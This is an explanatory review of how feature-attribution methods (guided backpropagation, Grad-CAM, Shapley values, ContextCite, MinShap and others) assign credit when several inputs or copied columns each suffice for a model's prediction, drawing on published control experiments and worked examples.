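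Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, studied redundancy that occurs naturally in long documents, which often repeat a fact, for example in a chart and in the sentence that describes it. The researchers gave four models six-page extracts containing such copies and looked at the questions each model answered correctly. Of these answers, 76% to 94% stayed correct when the researchers masked only the passage that the benchmark lists as the source, and 20% to 53% stayed correct when they masked every copy they had found. Each percentage is based on only 25 to 32 questions.

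Yuan and colleagues also ran ContextCite, which removes random blocks of text and fits a sparse linear model to the results. When a fact had copies, the listed passage received about a third of the credit it received when the fact appeared only once, and all the copies together received about as much as a single source. They conclude that the method splits the credit among the copies, but they report only averages because the rankings of individual blocks weren't very stable. An average of a third could come from dividing the credit evenly each time or from giving it all to a different copy each time, so a ratio for each question would be more informative here too.

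Their work also shows how an answer key can favour systems that cite redundant evidence. A citation benchmark compares a system's quotes with a list of correct ones, which often includes several quotes that state the same fact. A system that cites one sufficient quote then loses marks for omitting the others. Yuan and colleagues rescored 91 systems so that one copy could substitute for another. Among the 65 strongest systems, 11.4% of the pairwise rankings reversed. One system that cited few quotes rose from 20th to 4th, while GPT-4.1-mini, which cited about five per question, fell from 10th to 21st.

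Other benchmarks may leave out redundant cases. DocAttriBench finds the correct region by masking parts of a page one at a time, and it filters out ambiguous questions. Of the single-page questions that Yuan and colleagues had annotated, it kept 68% of those without copies and 37% of those with them. Yuan and colleagues didn't have the filtering records, so they can't be sure that the filter caused the difference. Even so, a method can do well on DocAttriBench while being tested on relatively few questions in which two passages each suffice.

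## How can fair sharing be told apart from marking everything?

Khakzar and colleagues gave a network two patches that each sufficed for the prediction, and guided backpropagation had the highest score, 0.703. But Shrikumar and colleagues point out that it gives both features zero in the small saturated network that computes the running example. If the method shared credit, it should give both features some credit there too. A few control experiments can show that it marks both patches for reasons that have little to do with the prediction.

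### Why guided backpropagation marks so much

Guided backpropagation discards negative signals, and in the small network the only route from the output to the features has a negative weight, so nothing gets through. But another network can compute the same function with two hidden units:

a = max(0, x1 + x2), b = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1), y = a − b.

At (1, 1), a = 2 and b = 1, so y is still 1. The true slopes are still zero, because raising either feature raises a and b equally and the two effects cancel in y. Guided backpropagation keeps the positive signal through a and drops the negative one through b, so it returns (1, 1).

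That looks like full credit for each sufficient feature. We can add a third feature through two more hidden units that cancel each other, so that y = a − b + max(0, x3) − max(0, x3). The third feature never changes the output, so it is a null feature. At (1, 1, 1), guided backpropagation keeps the positive half of each cancelling pair and returns (1, 1, 1), which gives the null feature as much credit as each sufficient one.

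A large image network has many positive routes, so it behaves more like the second network. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) derives what guided backpropagation returns for such a network when its weights are random. Each filter in the first layer looks at a small window of the image and fires only if its weights match the window's contents to some degree. Guided backpropagation adds up the filters that fired and have a positive weight to the output. These filters all partly resemble the window's contents and otherwise differ at random, so the differences average out and the sum approximates the window. Over all the windows, the result approximates the image, whichever class we ask about. An ordinary gradient also includes the filters with negative weights, which cancel the others and leave noise.

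Small windows matter because they need few filters. For windows of 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, Nie and colleagues estimate that at most about a thousand filters are enough to bring the error below 0.1. When every hidden unit saw the whole image, 70,000 units still gave a worse picture than 64 filters with small windows.

After training, the recovery is only partial because the network's first filters respond mostly to edges. Flat areas drop out, and the map looks like a clean outline of the object. The map still depends very little on the class. Nie and colleagues slightly changed a photograph of a panda so that the network VGG-16 labelled it "busby", a kind of fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, while the guided backpropagation map stayed almost the same. Giving random weights to the network's last, dense layers, which decide the class, also made almost no difference to the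 guided backpropagation map.

Other methods produce maps that barely depend on the class, for a different reason. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) studied methods that pass only positive credit backward, including a common version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which distributes each unit's credit among the units that feed it. Suppose two units each keep 70% of their credit at every step back and send 30% to the other. Credit that starts as (1, 0) becomes (0.7, 0.3), then (0.58, 0.42), and after five steps (0.505, 0.495). Credit that starts as (0, 1) ends as (0.495, 0.505). The starting credit represents the class we want to explain, so after enough layers the choice of class hardly affects the map.

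On 200 photographs, Sixt and colleagues compared each method's map for the correct class with its map for a random class. Methods with this problem scored very close to 1 for structural similarity, where 1 means the maps are identical, while the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. Of the tested methods that change backpropagation's rules in this way, only DeepLIFT avoided the problem, because it lets positive and negative credit influence each other. When they removed that mixing, DeepLIFT had the same problem.

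### A patch that should get nothing

We can test whether a method credits a patch for its effect on the output by giving it a patch that has no effect. Khakzar and colleagues put two patches on a background of noise, the first as evidence for class a and the second as evidence for class b. The optimisation that creates the second patch penalises any change the patch makes to the output for class a, both when it is alone on the noise and when the first patch is present. These are the only two cases to check, so if the second patch changes the output for class a in neither, it is a null feature for that class. They generated 1,000 such images with randomly chosen classes and used each method to explain the output for class a.

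The table gives their results for this test and for two tests of whether the map changes with the class. Lower is better in every column.

| Method | Null patch | Two patches, two classes | One patch, two classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extremal perturbations | 0.047 | 0.039 | 0.759 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.135 | 0.176 | 0.050 |
| IBA | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.295 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.452 | 0.469 | 0.845 |
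| Integrated gradients | 0.534 | 0.344 | 0.759 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.704 | 0.555 | 0.979 |
| Gradient | 0.835 | 0.469 | 0.684 |
| FullGrad | 1.00 | 0.931 | 0.951 |
| Deep SHAP | 1.03 | 0.507 | 0.934 |

Khakzar and colleagues describe the null-patch score as the null patch's share of all the credit assigned, although the formula they print sums over the other patch. By their description, FullGrad's score of 1.00 would mean that the useful patch got no credit, yet they say that FullGrad seems to treat every feature as important. The scores make more sense as the null patch's credit divided by the useful patch's credit, so that 1.00 means equal credit. Guided backpropagation would then give the null patch about 70% as much credit as the useful one.

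Deep SHAP can credit a null feature, even though the Shapley value it approximates always gives such a feature zero. Khakzar and colleagues blame the way Deep SHAP passes credit backward, which it takes from DeepLIFT. Sixt and colleagues found that DeepLIFT's maps depend on the class, but a map can depend on the class and still credit a null patch.

Another possible cause is that the patch has no effect as a whole, but its pixels have effects that cancel out. Suppose half of the pixels together raise the output by 1 and the other half lower it by 1. A method that credits them correctly gives the patch a total of 0, but the total is 2 if the method reports only absolute values. Some of the credit in the table could therefore reflect real effects. Testing the two halves separately would show whether their effects cancel.

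### Asking about another class

The next test also uses two patches, one made as evidence for class a and the other for class b. Neither should affect the other's class when both are present. A method that responds to the class should mark the first patch when explaining a and the second when explaining b. The score measures how much the maps for a and b overlap, pixel by pixel, and is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they don't overlap.

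Extremal perturbations, Grad-CAM and IBA did well. Khakzar and colleagues say that the gradient, guided backpropagation, Deep SHAP and integrated gradients switched slightly, but noisy maps can also produce a middling score. If every pixel's credit were a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each class, the maps would favour neither patch for either class. The smaller of two such numbers averages 1/3 and each number averages 1/2, so the score would be 2/3. Guided backpropagation's score of 0.555 therefore doesn't establish that it moved credit from one patch to the other. A low score such as Grad-CAM's is stronger evidence that credit moved, especially since Grad-CAM's maps are smooth.

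More methods had trouble when the image contained only one patch. Khakzar and colleagues made the patch evidence for class a and null for class b, then generated an explanation for each class. For every image and class, they divided the average credit inside the patch by the average outside it, then correlated the ratios for the two classes. Extremal perturbations went from the best score in the table to a correlation of 0.759. Khakzar and colleagues suggest that all removal-based methods may credit the only predictive feature in the image, even if it predicts another class.

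For extremal perturbations, a likely reason is the fixed area. The method has to keep some part of the image even when no part is evidence for the class, so a tiny effect could draw the mask to the patch. IBA has no fixed area to fill, which may be why its score was lower, but Khakzar and colleagues report that it also sometimes marked the same patch for both classes.

The correlation alone would be weak evidence, because it would still be 1 if a method gave the patch ten times as much credit for class a as for class b in every image. But in the example images, Grad-CAM was the only method that moved credit away from the patch when explaining class b.

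### Why Grad-CAM does better

The last convolutional layer of an image network has many channels, each of which records where some pattern occurs on a coarse grid. Grad-CAM weights each channel using the gradient of the class score, adds up the weighted channels, and enlarges the result to the size of the image. A channel that detects dog faces gets a large weight for "dog" and a small or negative one for "racket", so changing the class changes the map. The gradient also doesn't pass back through the early layers, where, according to Nie and colleagues, guided backpropagation picks up edges that have little to do with the class.

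The disadvantage is that the map is blurry. In ResNet-50, a common network, the grid has 7 × 7 cells, so each cell covers a seventh of the image's width. Khakzar and colleagues think this low resolution may explain why Grad-CAM gives the null patch little credit.

Both IBA and Grad-CAM++ can work at earlier layers, which give sharper maps. Khakzar and colleagues applied them to four layers of a ResNet, with layer 1 closest to the image.

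| Test and method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Null patch, IBA | 0.315 | 0.311 | 0.201 | 0.211 |
| Null patch, Grad-CAM++ | 0.827 | 0.906 | 0.815 | 0.453 |
| Two patches, IBA | 0.327 | 0.337 | 0.207 | 0.191 |
| Two patches, Grad-CAM++ | 0.977 | 0.948 | 0.899 | 0.469 |
| One patch, IBA | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.158 | 0.295 |
| One patch, Grad-CAM++ | 0.979 | 0.823 | 0.761 | 0.845 |

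Moving Grad-CAM++ to an earlier layer roughly doubles its scores on the two tests with two patches. At layer 1, its maps for two different classes are almost identical. Khakzar and colleagues conclude that the methods behave properly only at the final layer, but IBA does about as well at the third layer, and clearly better there on the test with one patch.

### Randomising the network

We can also change the network instead of the image. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared each new map with the original. It also tested randomising a single layer while leaving the others trained. If a method still marks both dogs after the network has lost everything it learned, the marks can't show how the trained network divided its evidence.

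Randomising layers changed the gradient and Grad-CAM maps, but the guided backpropagation maps stayed the same however many layers were randomised. Sixt and colleagues later confirmed that a bug had kept these maps identical when the early layers were randomised. In their corrected tests, guided backpropagation maps still did not depend on the later layers.

The signs of integrated gradients' credits became unrelated to the original signs as soon as the top layers were random, but the sizes of the credits still followed the outline of the object. The method multiplies each slope by the difference between the pixel and its reference value, so the image still affects the credits even when the slopes are meaningless. A heat map that shows only sizes would hide the change in signs. Adebayo and colleagues also show that an edge detector, which uses no model, produces pictures similar to some attribution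 maps.

Another test used a network trained on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Guided backpropagation still gave positive credit to most of a handwritten digit.

The test can give a misleading result if the image contains only one object. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a method should mark a digit on a blank background, but may also mark it when the network is random. They therefore joined pairs of photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the espresso's group of classes. Guided backpropagation marked both photographs for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one.

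This result can be compatible with the null-patch result because the irrelevant objects differ. The baboon is irrelevant to every class the network can return, so the network can learn to filter it out early, and guided backpropagation shows what gets through the filters. The null patch is strong evidence for another class, so the network has to keep that information. Guided backpropagation can therefore leave out an object that the network always ignores and still mark one that matters only for a different prediction. Yona and Greenfeld show example maps rather than a score over many images, so it is unclear how consistently the method left out the second object.

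Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, extend the mathematical result on guided backpropagation to LRP and two related methods. They argue that these maps represent the input information used in a decision instead of a score for each input. Such a map can be useful, but it doesn't divide credit, so if it marked two dogs, we could conclude only that information about both passed through the network.

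They also summarise an earlier criticism from *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022). When the upper layers are randomised, large activations in the lower layers tend to stay large and keep contributing strongly to the output, so some similarity between the maps before and after randomisation may accurately reflect the randomised network. The 2022 paper also found that methods rank differently on randomisation tests and on tests that remove parts of the image. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) still uses the randomisation test, but only as a complementary diagnostic.

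The result can also depend on how researchers measure similarity. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) examines a medical image model with a built-in explanation map. After full randomisation, the top 10% of patches in the old and new maps overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. But the two maps' cosine similarity was 0.963, which on its own looks like a clear failure. Smooth maps without negative values can have a high cosine similarity even when they rank the patches differently.

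*Playing the network backward* (2026) reports a similar effect for LIME and Kernel SHAP on 565 photographs. On two networks, the shapes in their maps stayed similar after randomisation, with a correlation of about 0.86, although the pixel rankings changed a great deal. These methods first divide the image into regions and then credit each region, so the outlines remain whatever the network does.

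Comparing attribution maps directly with the input helps to tell fair sharing apart from marking everything. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains weather-type forecasting models, randomises the weights with five seeds and runs four paired tests. These include comparisons of the trained model's map with the random model's, and of each map with the input. If both maps closely resemble the input, the method may just be copying it.

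Even a perfect result on the randomisation test wouldn't show that a method shares credit. The gradient passes the test, but it gives both features zero credit at the saturated input of the running example.

### Combining the tests

Suppose we have an image with two patches, A and B, and a method that marks both. We first check the output with neither patch, each one alone, and both, to make sure that either suffices. We can then make three changes and explain the prediction again each time:

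- Replace B with a null patch of the same size and similar contrast.
- Keep both patches and ask about a class that neither supports.
- Remove B by restoring the reference values.

The first two changes follow the experiments of Khakzar and colleagues. The third comes from the arithmetic of the running example, and none of the experiments above includes it. When both features are present, the Shapley value gives each 1/2. Removing B raises A's credit to 1, because A then accounts for the whole rise in output. A method that marks everything leaves A's credit unchanged.

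The table shows the credits to A and B under several rules, where m stands for whatever amount an indiscriminate method assigns.

| Rule | A and B both suffice | B replaced by a null patch | Unsupported class | A's credit with B removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley value | (1/2, 1/2) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | 1 |
| Full credit to each | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | 1 |
| Smallest sufficient region | (1, 0) or (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | 1 |
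| Removing one at a time | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | 1 |
| Marks everything | (m, m) | (m, m) | (m, m) | m |

No single change distinguishes all of these rules. Removing B leaves A's credit unchanged both under the rule that gives full credit to each, where it stays at 1, and under indiscriminate marking, where it stays at m. The null patch and the unsupported class separate those two, but they can't distinguish sharing from full credit or from choosing one patch. We also need the unscaled credits, because software often rescales each heat map so that its brightest point has the same value, which would hide a rise from 1/2 to 1.

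The initial check of the outputs matters for the same reason. If the two features formed a plain sum, A's Shapley value would stay at 1/2 after we removed B, and fair sharing would look like indiscriminate marking. If they formed an AND, A's value would fall to 0.

Guided backpropagation's high score with two sufficient patches is not evidence of sharing, because the method does badly on the changes that have been tried. It gave the null patch substantial credit, and its score of 0.979 with a single patch suggests that it marked the patch for both classes. In the network with hidden units a and b, removing the second feature leaves the first feature's credit at 1, so the method would probably show no change in a larger network either.

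Extremal perturbations have the lowest score with a null patch and with two patches for two classes. These scores show that the method usually finds the right patch when only one is right. They don't show that it shares credit, and with two sufficient patches it tends to keep only one. To check this with the third change, we would have to remove each patch in turn. Removing the unmarked patch should leave the mask in place, while removing the marked one should move the mask to the other patch. The unsupported class is a separate problem, because the method may mark a patch that isn't evidence for that class.

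Grad-CAM does well on all three published controls, so of the methods in the table, it is the most likely to mark both patches because both matter. It could still split the credit unequally. A method that gave A 0.9 and B 0.1 would pass the null-patch and class tests, and if it satisfied completeness, A's credit would rise to 1 when B was removed. To test for equal sharing, we would have to compare the two credits and check that each doubles when we remove the other patch.

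The third change could also give a misleading result for Grad-CAM. A ResNet averages the last layer's activations over the image and takes a weighted sum for each class, so the class score before the softmax is a sum over locations. If the two patches are redundant only in the final probability, each may still add its own amount to that score. Removing B would then leave A's Grad-CAM credit unchanged, even though the method isn't marking everything. The experimenter therefore has to check that either patch alone suffices for the output that the method explains.

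## Does it matter whether the redundancy lies in the model or in the data?

The two patches in Khakzar and colleagues' experiments were redundant because of how the network responded to them. In a table of data, two columns can be redundant because they always carry the same information, such as a patient's weight in kilograms and in pounds. A model trained on that table may use both columns or only one and predict equally well either way. How much credit each column should get depends on whether we want to explain the model or the data.

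### Three models that agree on all the data

Suppose two columns of 0s and 1s are equal in every row. The table compares three models that fit such data: the running example, which computes an OR; f = x1, which uses only the first column; and the linear model f = (x1 + x2)/2, which weights both columns equally.

| Input | In the data? | OR | First column only | Equal weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
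| (0, 0) | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | never | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | never | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The models differ only on inputs that never occur. At (1, 1), only the OR is saturated, because its output stays at 1 if we change either column to 0. The same change to the first column lowers the second model's output to 0 and the third model's to 0.5. The OR's inputs would be redundant even if the columns were unrelated, whereas in the other two models the redundancy comes entirely from the data.

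### Two ways to remove a column

For tabular data, software often removes a feature by replacing its value with values drawn from the dataset. Independent removal draws them without regard to the features we keep, while conditional removal draws only from rows that match the kept features' values. Many researchers call the first "interventional" or "marginal" and the second "observational".

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) illustrates the difference with the model f = x1 and a second column that always equals the first. The shared value is 0 or 1, each with probability 1/2, and we want to explain the input (1, 1). If we remove both columns, the average output is 1/2. If we keep the first column, the output is 1 whether or not we keep the second.

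The two kinds of removal give different outputs when we keep only the second column. Independent removal makes x1 a coin flip, so the average output is 1/2. Conditional removal uses only rows with x2 = 1, where x1 is also always 1, so the output is 1.

Under independent removal, the second column adds nothing in either order, so the Shapley values are (1/2, 0). Under conditional removal, whichever column comes first adds 1/2 and the other adds 0, so the Shapley values are (1/4, 1/4). Both pairs sum to 1/2, the rise from the average output to the output at (1, 1).

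The same calculation works for all three models. When we remove both columns, we draw them together from one row, so they stay equal.

| Model | Independent: Shapley value | Independent: removing one at a time | Conditional: Shapley value | Conditional: removing one at a time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OR | (1/4, 1/4) | (0, 0) | (1/4, 1/4) | (0, 0) |
| First column only | (1/2, 0) | (1/2, 0) | (1/4, 1/4) | (0, 0) |
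| Equal weights | (1/4, 1/4) | (1/4, 1/4) | (1/4, 1/4) | (0, 0) |

Conditional removal gives all three models the same credits because it runs them only on inputs that occur, and they agree on those inputs. Each model then looks like the running example, since knowing either column is enough to know the output. Independent removal distinguishes the model that uses one column from the other two. To tell the OR model from the equal-weights model, we also have to remove the columns one at a time.

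An unused column can get credit even if the columns aren't identical. If their correlation is ρ, conditional removal gives the unused column ρ/4 in this example. At a correlation of 0.8, the used column gets 0.3 and the unused column gets 0.2. At −0.6, the unused column gets −0.15. Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026), in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, prove more generally that, for the same model, the credit for a feature the model never uses can be positive in one dataset and negative in another.

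### The argument for explaining the model

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice depends on what the attribution is for. Janzing and colleagues think that removing a feature independently of the others is correct in general. They distinguish the real properties of an object from the numbers someone enters into a program. A patient can't gain kilograms without gaining pounds, but typing a new number into the kilogram field leaves the pound field unchanged. To measure how one input affects the program's output, we should therefore change that input without adjusting the others to match. This argument doesn't require knowing how the features affect each other in the world.

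Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) object to conditional removal on similar grounds. Their Dummy axiom, as Chen and colleagues explain it, requires zero credit for a feature if changing its value never changes the model's output. Conditional removal violates this axiom for f = x1, where it gives the second column a credit of 1/4.

The Shapley value always gives a null feature zero, but Janzing and colleagues point out that this axiom applies to the table of outputs for each set of features, not to the model itself. Conditional removal produces a table in which keeping the second column raises the output from 1/2 to 1, so the column isn't null there and can receive credit even though the model ignores it.

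Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional removal but used independent removal as an approximation, because it is much easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues think SHAP should have been defined with independent removal. In their view, later work that estimates the conditional values more accurately makes the method worse.

Their experiments provide less support than the causal argument. They explained linear models and took a feature's correct credit to be its coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean. Independent removal came closer to these credits than conditional removal did, on both simulated data and smartphone motion data. But Chen and colleagues note that this formula is the Shapley value of a linear model under independent removal. The experiments therefore measure how far conditional removal departs from the answer that supporters of independent removal already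 prefer.

Chen and colleagues' loan experiment has a similar limitation. They trained a logistic regression to predict which borrowers would default, ranked each applicant's features by credit, and replaced up to ten of them with their averages, one after another. The predicted log odds of default fell much more with the ranking from independent removal. That ranking is useful to an applicant who wants to know which inputs would change the bank's decision. But the log odds in this model are a weighted sum of the features, so the credit from independent removal already equals the change from setting a feature to its average. The experiment also assumes that an applicant can change one feature while the correlated ones stay the same.

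Sundararajan and Najmi raise another objection, which applies to both kinds of removal. Suppose the function is (x1 + x2)/2, and x1 is 1 in 90% of rows and x2 in 10%, independently of each other. At (1, 1), the credits are 0.05 and 0.45, although the function weights the two features equally. Janzing and colleagues reply that the more unusual value should get more credit because it contributes more to the difference from the average output. With the same frequencies, the OR still gives each feature 0.045, because either one alone raises the average output from 0.91 to 1.

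### The argument for explaining the data

Independent removal runs the model on inputs that may be impossible, such as a patient who weighs 80 kilograms and 50 pounds. The training data doesn't determine what the model should return for such a patient. Mohseni and colleagues make this objection about malware scanners. A file's byte frequencies, text strings and randomness all depend on how it was compiled or compressed, so combining some of these features from one file with the rest from another can produce a description that fits no real file.

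One reply is that the three models above differ only on impossible inputs, so a method that avoids such inputs can't distinguish them. But a researcher may not care which model they have. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated each patient's response to a drug as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They fitted a linear model with the Lasso, a method that sets many weights to zero. Ranking genes by Shapley values recovered more of the 40 with conditional removal than with independent removal. If two genes carry the same information, the Lasso may keep the wrong one, but conditional removal still credits the other.

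They got a similar improvement by changing the model from the Lasso to the Elastic Net, a related method that tends to spread weight across correlated columns. With independent removal, the Elastic Net recovered more of the true genes than the Lasso did. Suppose two columns are identical and their weights have to add up to 1. The Lasso penalises the sum of the weights' sizes, which is 1 for both (1, 0) and (1/2, 1/2). The Elastic Net also penalises the sum of their squares, which is 1 for (1, 0) but only 1/2 for (1/2, 1/2), so it weights both columns equally, and independent removal then splits the credit too. Preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop, while tuning and fitting the Elastic Net took seconds.

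Conditional removal can also show that a model depends indirectly on a feature it doesn't include. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, using records of 25,535 people. Independent removal gave no credit to body mass index, which the model didn't include, while conditional removal gave it some because it correlates with the included features. The same approach could reveal that a model uses substitutes for a sensitive feature, such as race, that its developers excluded. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary correlation analysis could also find such substitutes.

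*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) takes a middle position, in which the credits depend on how the features cause one another. If two correlated features have a common cause, the credits match those from independent removal. If the features affect each other, the credits match those from conditional removal. If only one affects the other, the credits depend on which one it is. Suppose one column records whether a switch is on and the other whether the lamp it controls is lit. Setting the switch to "on" also lights the lamp, so if the model uses only the lamp column, each column gets a credit of 1/4. Changing the lamp doesn't move the switch, so if the model uses only the switch column, the lamp gets zero. Applying the method requires knowing which column is the cause, which can't be inferred from the data alone when the two columns are always equal.

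### Copied columns in malware detectors

Mohseni and colleagues tested how adding exact copies of features to EMBER-2018, a malware dataset, affects credit. Their detectors used LightGBM and XGBoost, which build a prediction from many small decision trees. Both detectors were accurate before the copies were added, with an AUC of 0.990, where 1 means that the detector ranks every malicious file above every harmless one.

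Adding one copy of each of 20 features didn't change the LightGBM detector's accuracy, but it reduced the originals' total credit from 4.08 to 2.061, a loss of 49.5%. The copies received 2.262. As Mohseni and colleagues increased the number of copied columns to 100, the average loss was 44.6% and the median 44.3%. Losses were less consistent with XGBoost, where the average was 37.9% and the median 28.9%. Some groups of features lost more than 80% of their credit, and others occasionally gained credit.

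Mohseni and colleagues present the result as confirming their theorem about conditional removal, in which m columns with the same information each get 1/m of the credit. That theorem concerns a model that uses only one of the columns, but the experiment looks more like a case where the model spreads its weight over equal columns. Although Mohseni and colleagues call the detectors fixed, they explain the results by how the trees choose between identical columns when splitting the data. Trees could make that choice only if the copies were present during training. One tree may use the original and another its copy, so together the trees use both.

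Their explanation for why the loss levels off near one half supports the same reading. They say that extra copies enter few or no splits, so the trees still use about two versions of each feature. Under conditional removal, however, a copy gets its share whether or not the model uses it. The difference between LightGBM and XGBoost also fits this reading, because the two programs can break the same tie differently.

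Losing half the credit isn't necessarily a fault. The originals and their copies together received 4.323, only 6% more than the originals received without the copies, so a reader who added each original's credit to its copy's would reach nearly the same conclusion as before. A reader who looked only at individual columns might wrongly conclude that the originals had become less important.

Some proposed reliability tests use only the credits of individual columns. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, give the example of a table that records temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. Their test deletes one column's credit from the explanation and compares the rest with a new explanation computed after merging the two columns. In the running example, the Shapley value gives credits of (1/2, 1/2). Deleting one leaves 1/2, but the merged feature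 gets 1, so the Shapley value fails the test. Giving each feature full credit, (1, 1), passes. If the test added the two credits instead of deleting one, the Shapley value would pass and full credit would fail. A low score may therefore reflect how the test merges credits rather than unstable explanations.

### A redundant pair in a forecasting model

In *TempShap*, Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a redundant pair's value different methods recover. Their own method explains forecasts made from sequences of measurements. It computes a Shapley value for each feature at each time step, crediting the feature for reducing the forecast's squared error rather than for raising the output. It removes a measurement by replacing it with that feature's average in the training data, a simple form of independent removal.

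They created two equally noisy copies of one signal that determined the correct forecast, along with six irrelevant features. The pair's joint value is the increase in error when both copies are missing. The table gives the percentage of that value each method assigned to the pair, averaged over ten runs, with the standard deviation.

| Correlation between the copies | Shapley value | Removing one measurement at a time |
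| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.98 | 104 ± 8 | 50 ± 3 |
| 0.80 | 109 ± 10 | 42 ± 8 |
| 0.20 | 72 ± 47 | 84 ± 32 |

Zhao and colleagues say one-at-a-time removal scores low because the remaining copy makes up for the missing one. But the score would be near 0% if the network computed an OR, since removing one copy would have no effect, and near 100% if the network used only one copy.

We would expect a score of 50% from a network that averages the two copies, a sensible strategy because averaging cancels some of their noise. Suppose the correct forecast is 1, the network returns (x1 + x2)/2, and a missing copy counts as 0. The squared error is 0 with both copies, (1 − 1/2)² = 1/4 with one, and 1 with neither. Removing either copy alone therefore raises the error by 1/4. These two increases add up to 1/2, while the joint value is 1. The Shapley value averages the error reduction from adding a copy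 second (1/4) and first (3/4), so each copy gets 1/2 and the two shares add up to the joint value.

The model in the test therefore most likely spreads its weight over identical columns. The shortfall comes from squaring the error. If we measured the forecast instead, removing either copy would lower it by 1/2, and the two credits would add up to 1.

The Shapley value may not give the pair its joint value, because completeness fixes only the total over all features. When Zhao and colleagues removed a feature's entire history instead of single measurements, the pair received 347% of its joint value, with a standard deviation of 124 percentage points. They suggest that removing the whole history of only one of two nearly identical copies gives the network very unrealistic inputs.

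Zhao and colleagues also used deletion curves to compare rankings on real forecasts of weather, equipment temperature and exchange rates. When they replaced measurements with averages, the Shapley ranking beat one-at-a-time removal in 26 of 27 runs. When they estimated the missing measurements from the remaining ones, a form of conditional removal, it did so in only 11. The credits were also computed by replacing measurements with averages, which may favour the Shapley ranking in the first comparison. They leave the reason for the reversal open.

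### From sharing credit to finding redundant columns

*MinShap* selects features by taking each one's smallest gain over the sampled orders, rather than the average gain used in the Shapley value. If the smallest gain is close enough to zero, the method treats the feature as redundant.

The paper illustrates this with a chain in which X1 influences X2, X2 influences X3, and X3 influences the outcome, with noise added at each step. The Shapley values of X1, X2 and X3 are 0.33, 0.83 and 1.83. X1 and X2 help predict the outcome when X3 is missing, but neither adds anything once X3 is known. Their smallest gains are therefore 0, while X3's is 1, so MinShap keeps only X3.

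MinShap fits a new model for each set of columns, so it tests redundancy in the data and doesn't explain any of the three models above. If two columns are identical, a new model can predict as well with either one as with both. Each column adds nothing when it comes after the other, so both score zero. As with one-at-a-time removal, it isn't safe to delete both, so an analyst should delete one and run the test again.

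MinShap assumes null monotonicity, which means that a feature that adds nothing to some set of features also adds nothing to any larger set. Under this condition, the smallest gain is zero exactly when the feature adds nothing to all the others together. In theory, then, MinShap tests for the same thing as LOCO, which refits the model without one column, but MinShap may give more stable answers on limited data. In 100 simulations with 3,000 rows each, the sets of features that MinShap selected had an average overlap of 0.78 to 0.98 across four kinds of data, where 1 means identical sets. For LOCO, the average overlap was 0.67 to 0.74. Some columns in these simulations had correlations of up to 0.9, but none were exact copies. In further simulations with smaller samples, MinShap missed more of the useful features, and LOCO did better overall.

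The paper also proposes applying MinShap to the components of a neural network, such as attention heads. It acknowledges that interactions between components can violate null monotonicity. In the AND, for example, each component adds nothing by itself but matters once the other is present. Its smallest gain is therefore 0, as in the OR, so MinShap would mark both components as redundant.

*MCIR* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score for the information that a feature provides about a model's output beyond what similar features already provide. Two equal columns both score zero under all three models, even when the model uses only the first column. The score can show that neither column carries unique information, but not which one the model uses. Its advantage over other methods was clearest on synthetic data with near-duplicate columns, and the results on real data were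 mixed.

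## Can an explanation list every sufficient set instead of choosing?

If two features each suffice, an explanation can report both sets instead of picking one or dividing the credit. In the running example, the minimal sufficient sets are {1} and {2}, where each number stands for a feature. The AND function has only one minimal sufficient set, {1, 2}. Listing the sets therefore distinguishes the two functions, even though the Shapley value gives them the same credits, (1/2, 1/2).

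### How many regions of a photograph suffice

For *One Explanation is Not Enough*, a group at Oregon State University searched 50,000 ImageNet validation images for small regions that keep at least 90% of a VGG network's confidence. They divided each image into a 7 × 7 grid of patches and blacked out every patch outside the region they were testing.

A grid of 49 patches has more than 500 trillion possible regions, so the group used beam search, which keeps a fixed number of candidate regions at each step. The largest search starts from the 15 patches that a heat map ranks highest. At each step, it tries 15 additions to every candidate, runs the network on the results, and keeps the 15 regions with the highest confidence. It repeats this until the regions reach the threshold. In the running example, keeping two candidates would be enough to return both features.

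About 80% of the images had a sufficient region of at most 10 patches, or a fifth of the image. Grad-CAM found regions that small for only about half of the images, as did I-GOS, a mask search by the same group.

The number of regions per image that share no patches is less clear, because two tables in the paper conflict. One gives an average of 1.87, with two as the most common number. In the other, 79% of images have only one such region, 15% have two and 3% have three or four, which implies an average of about 1.2.

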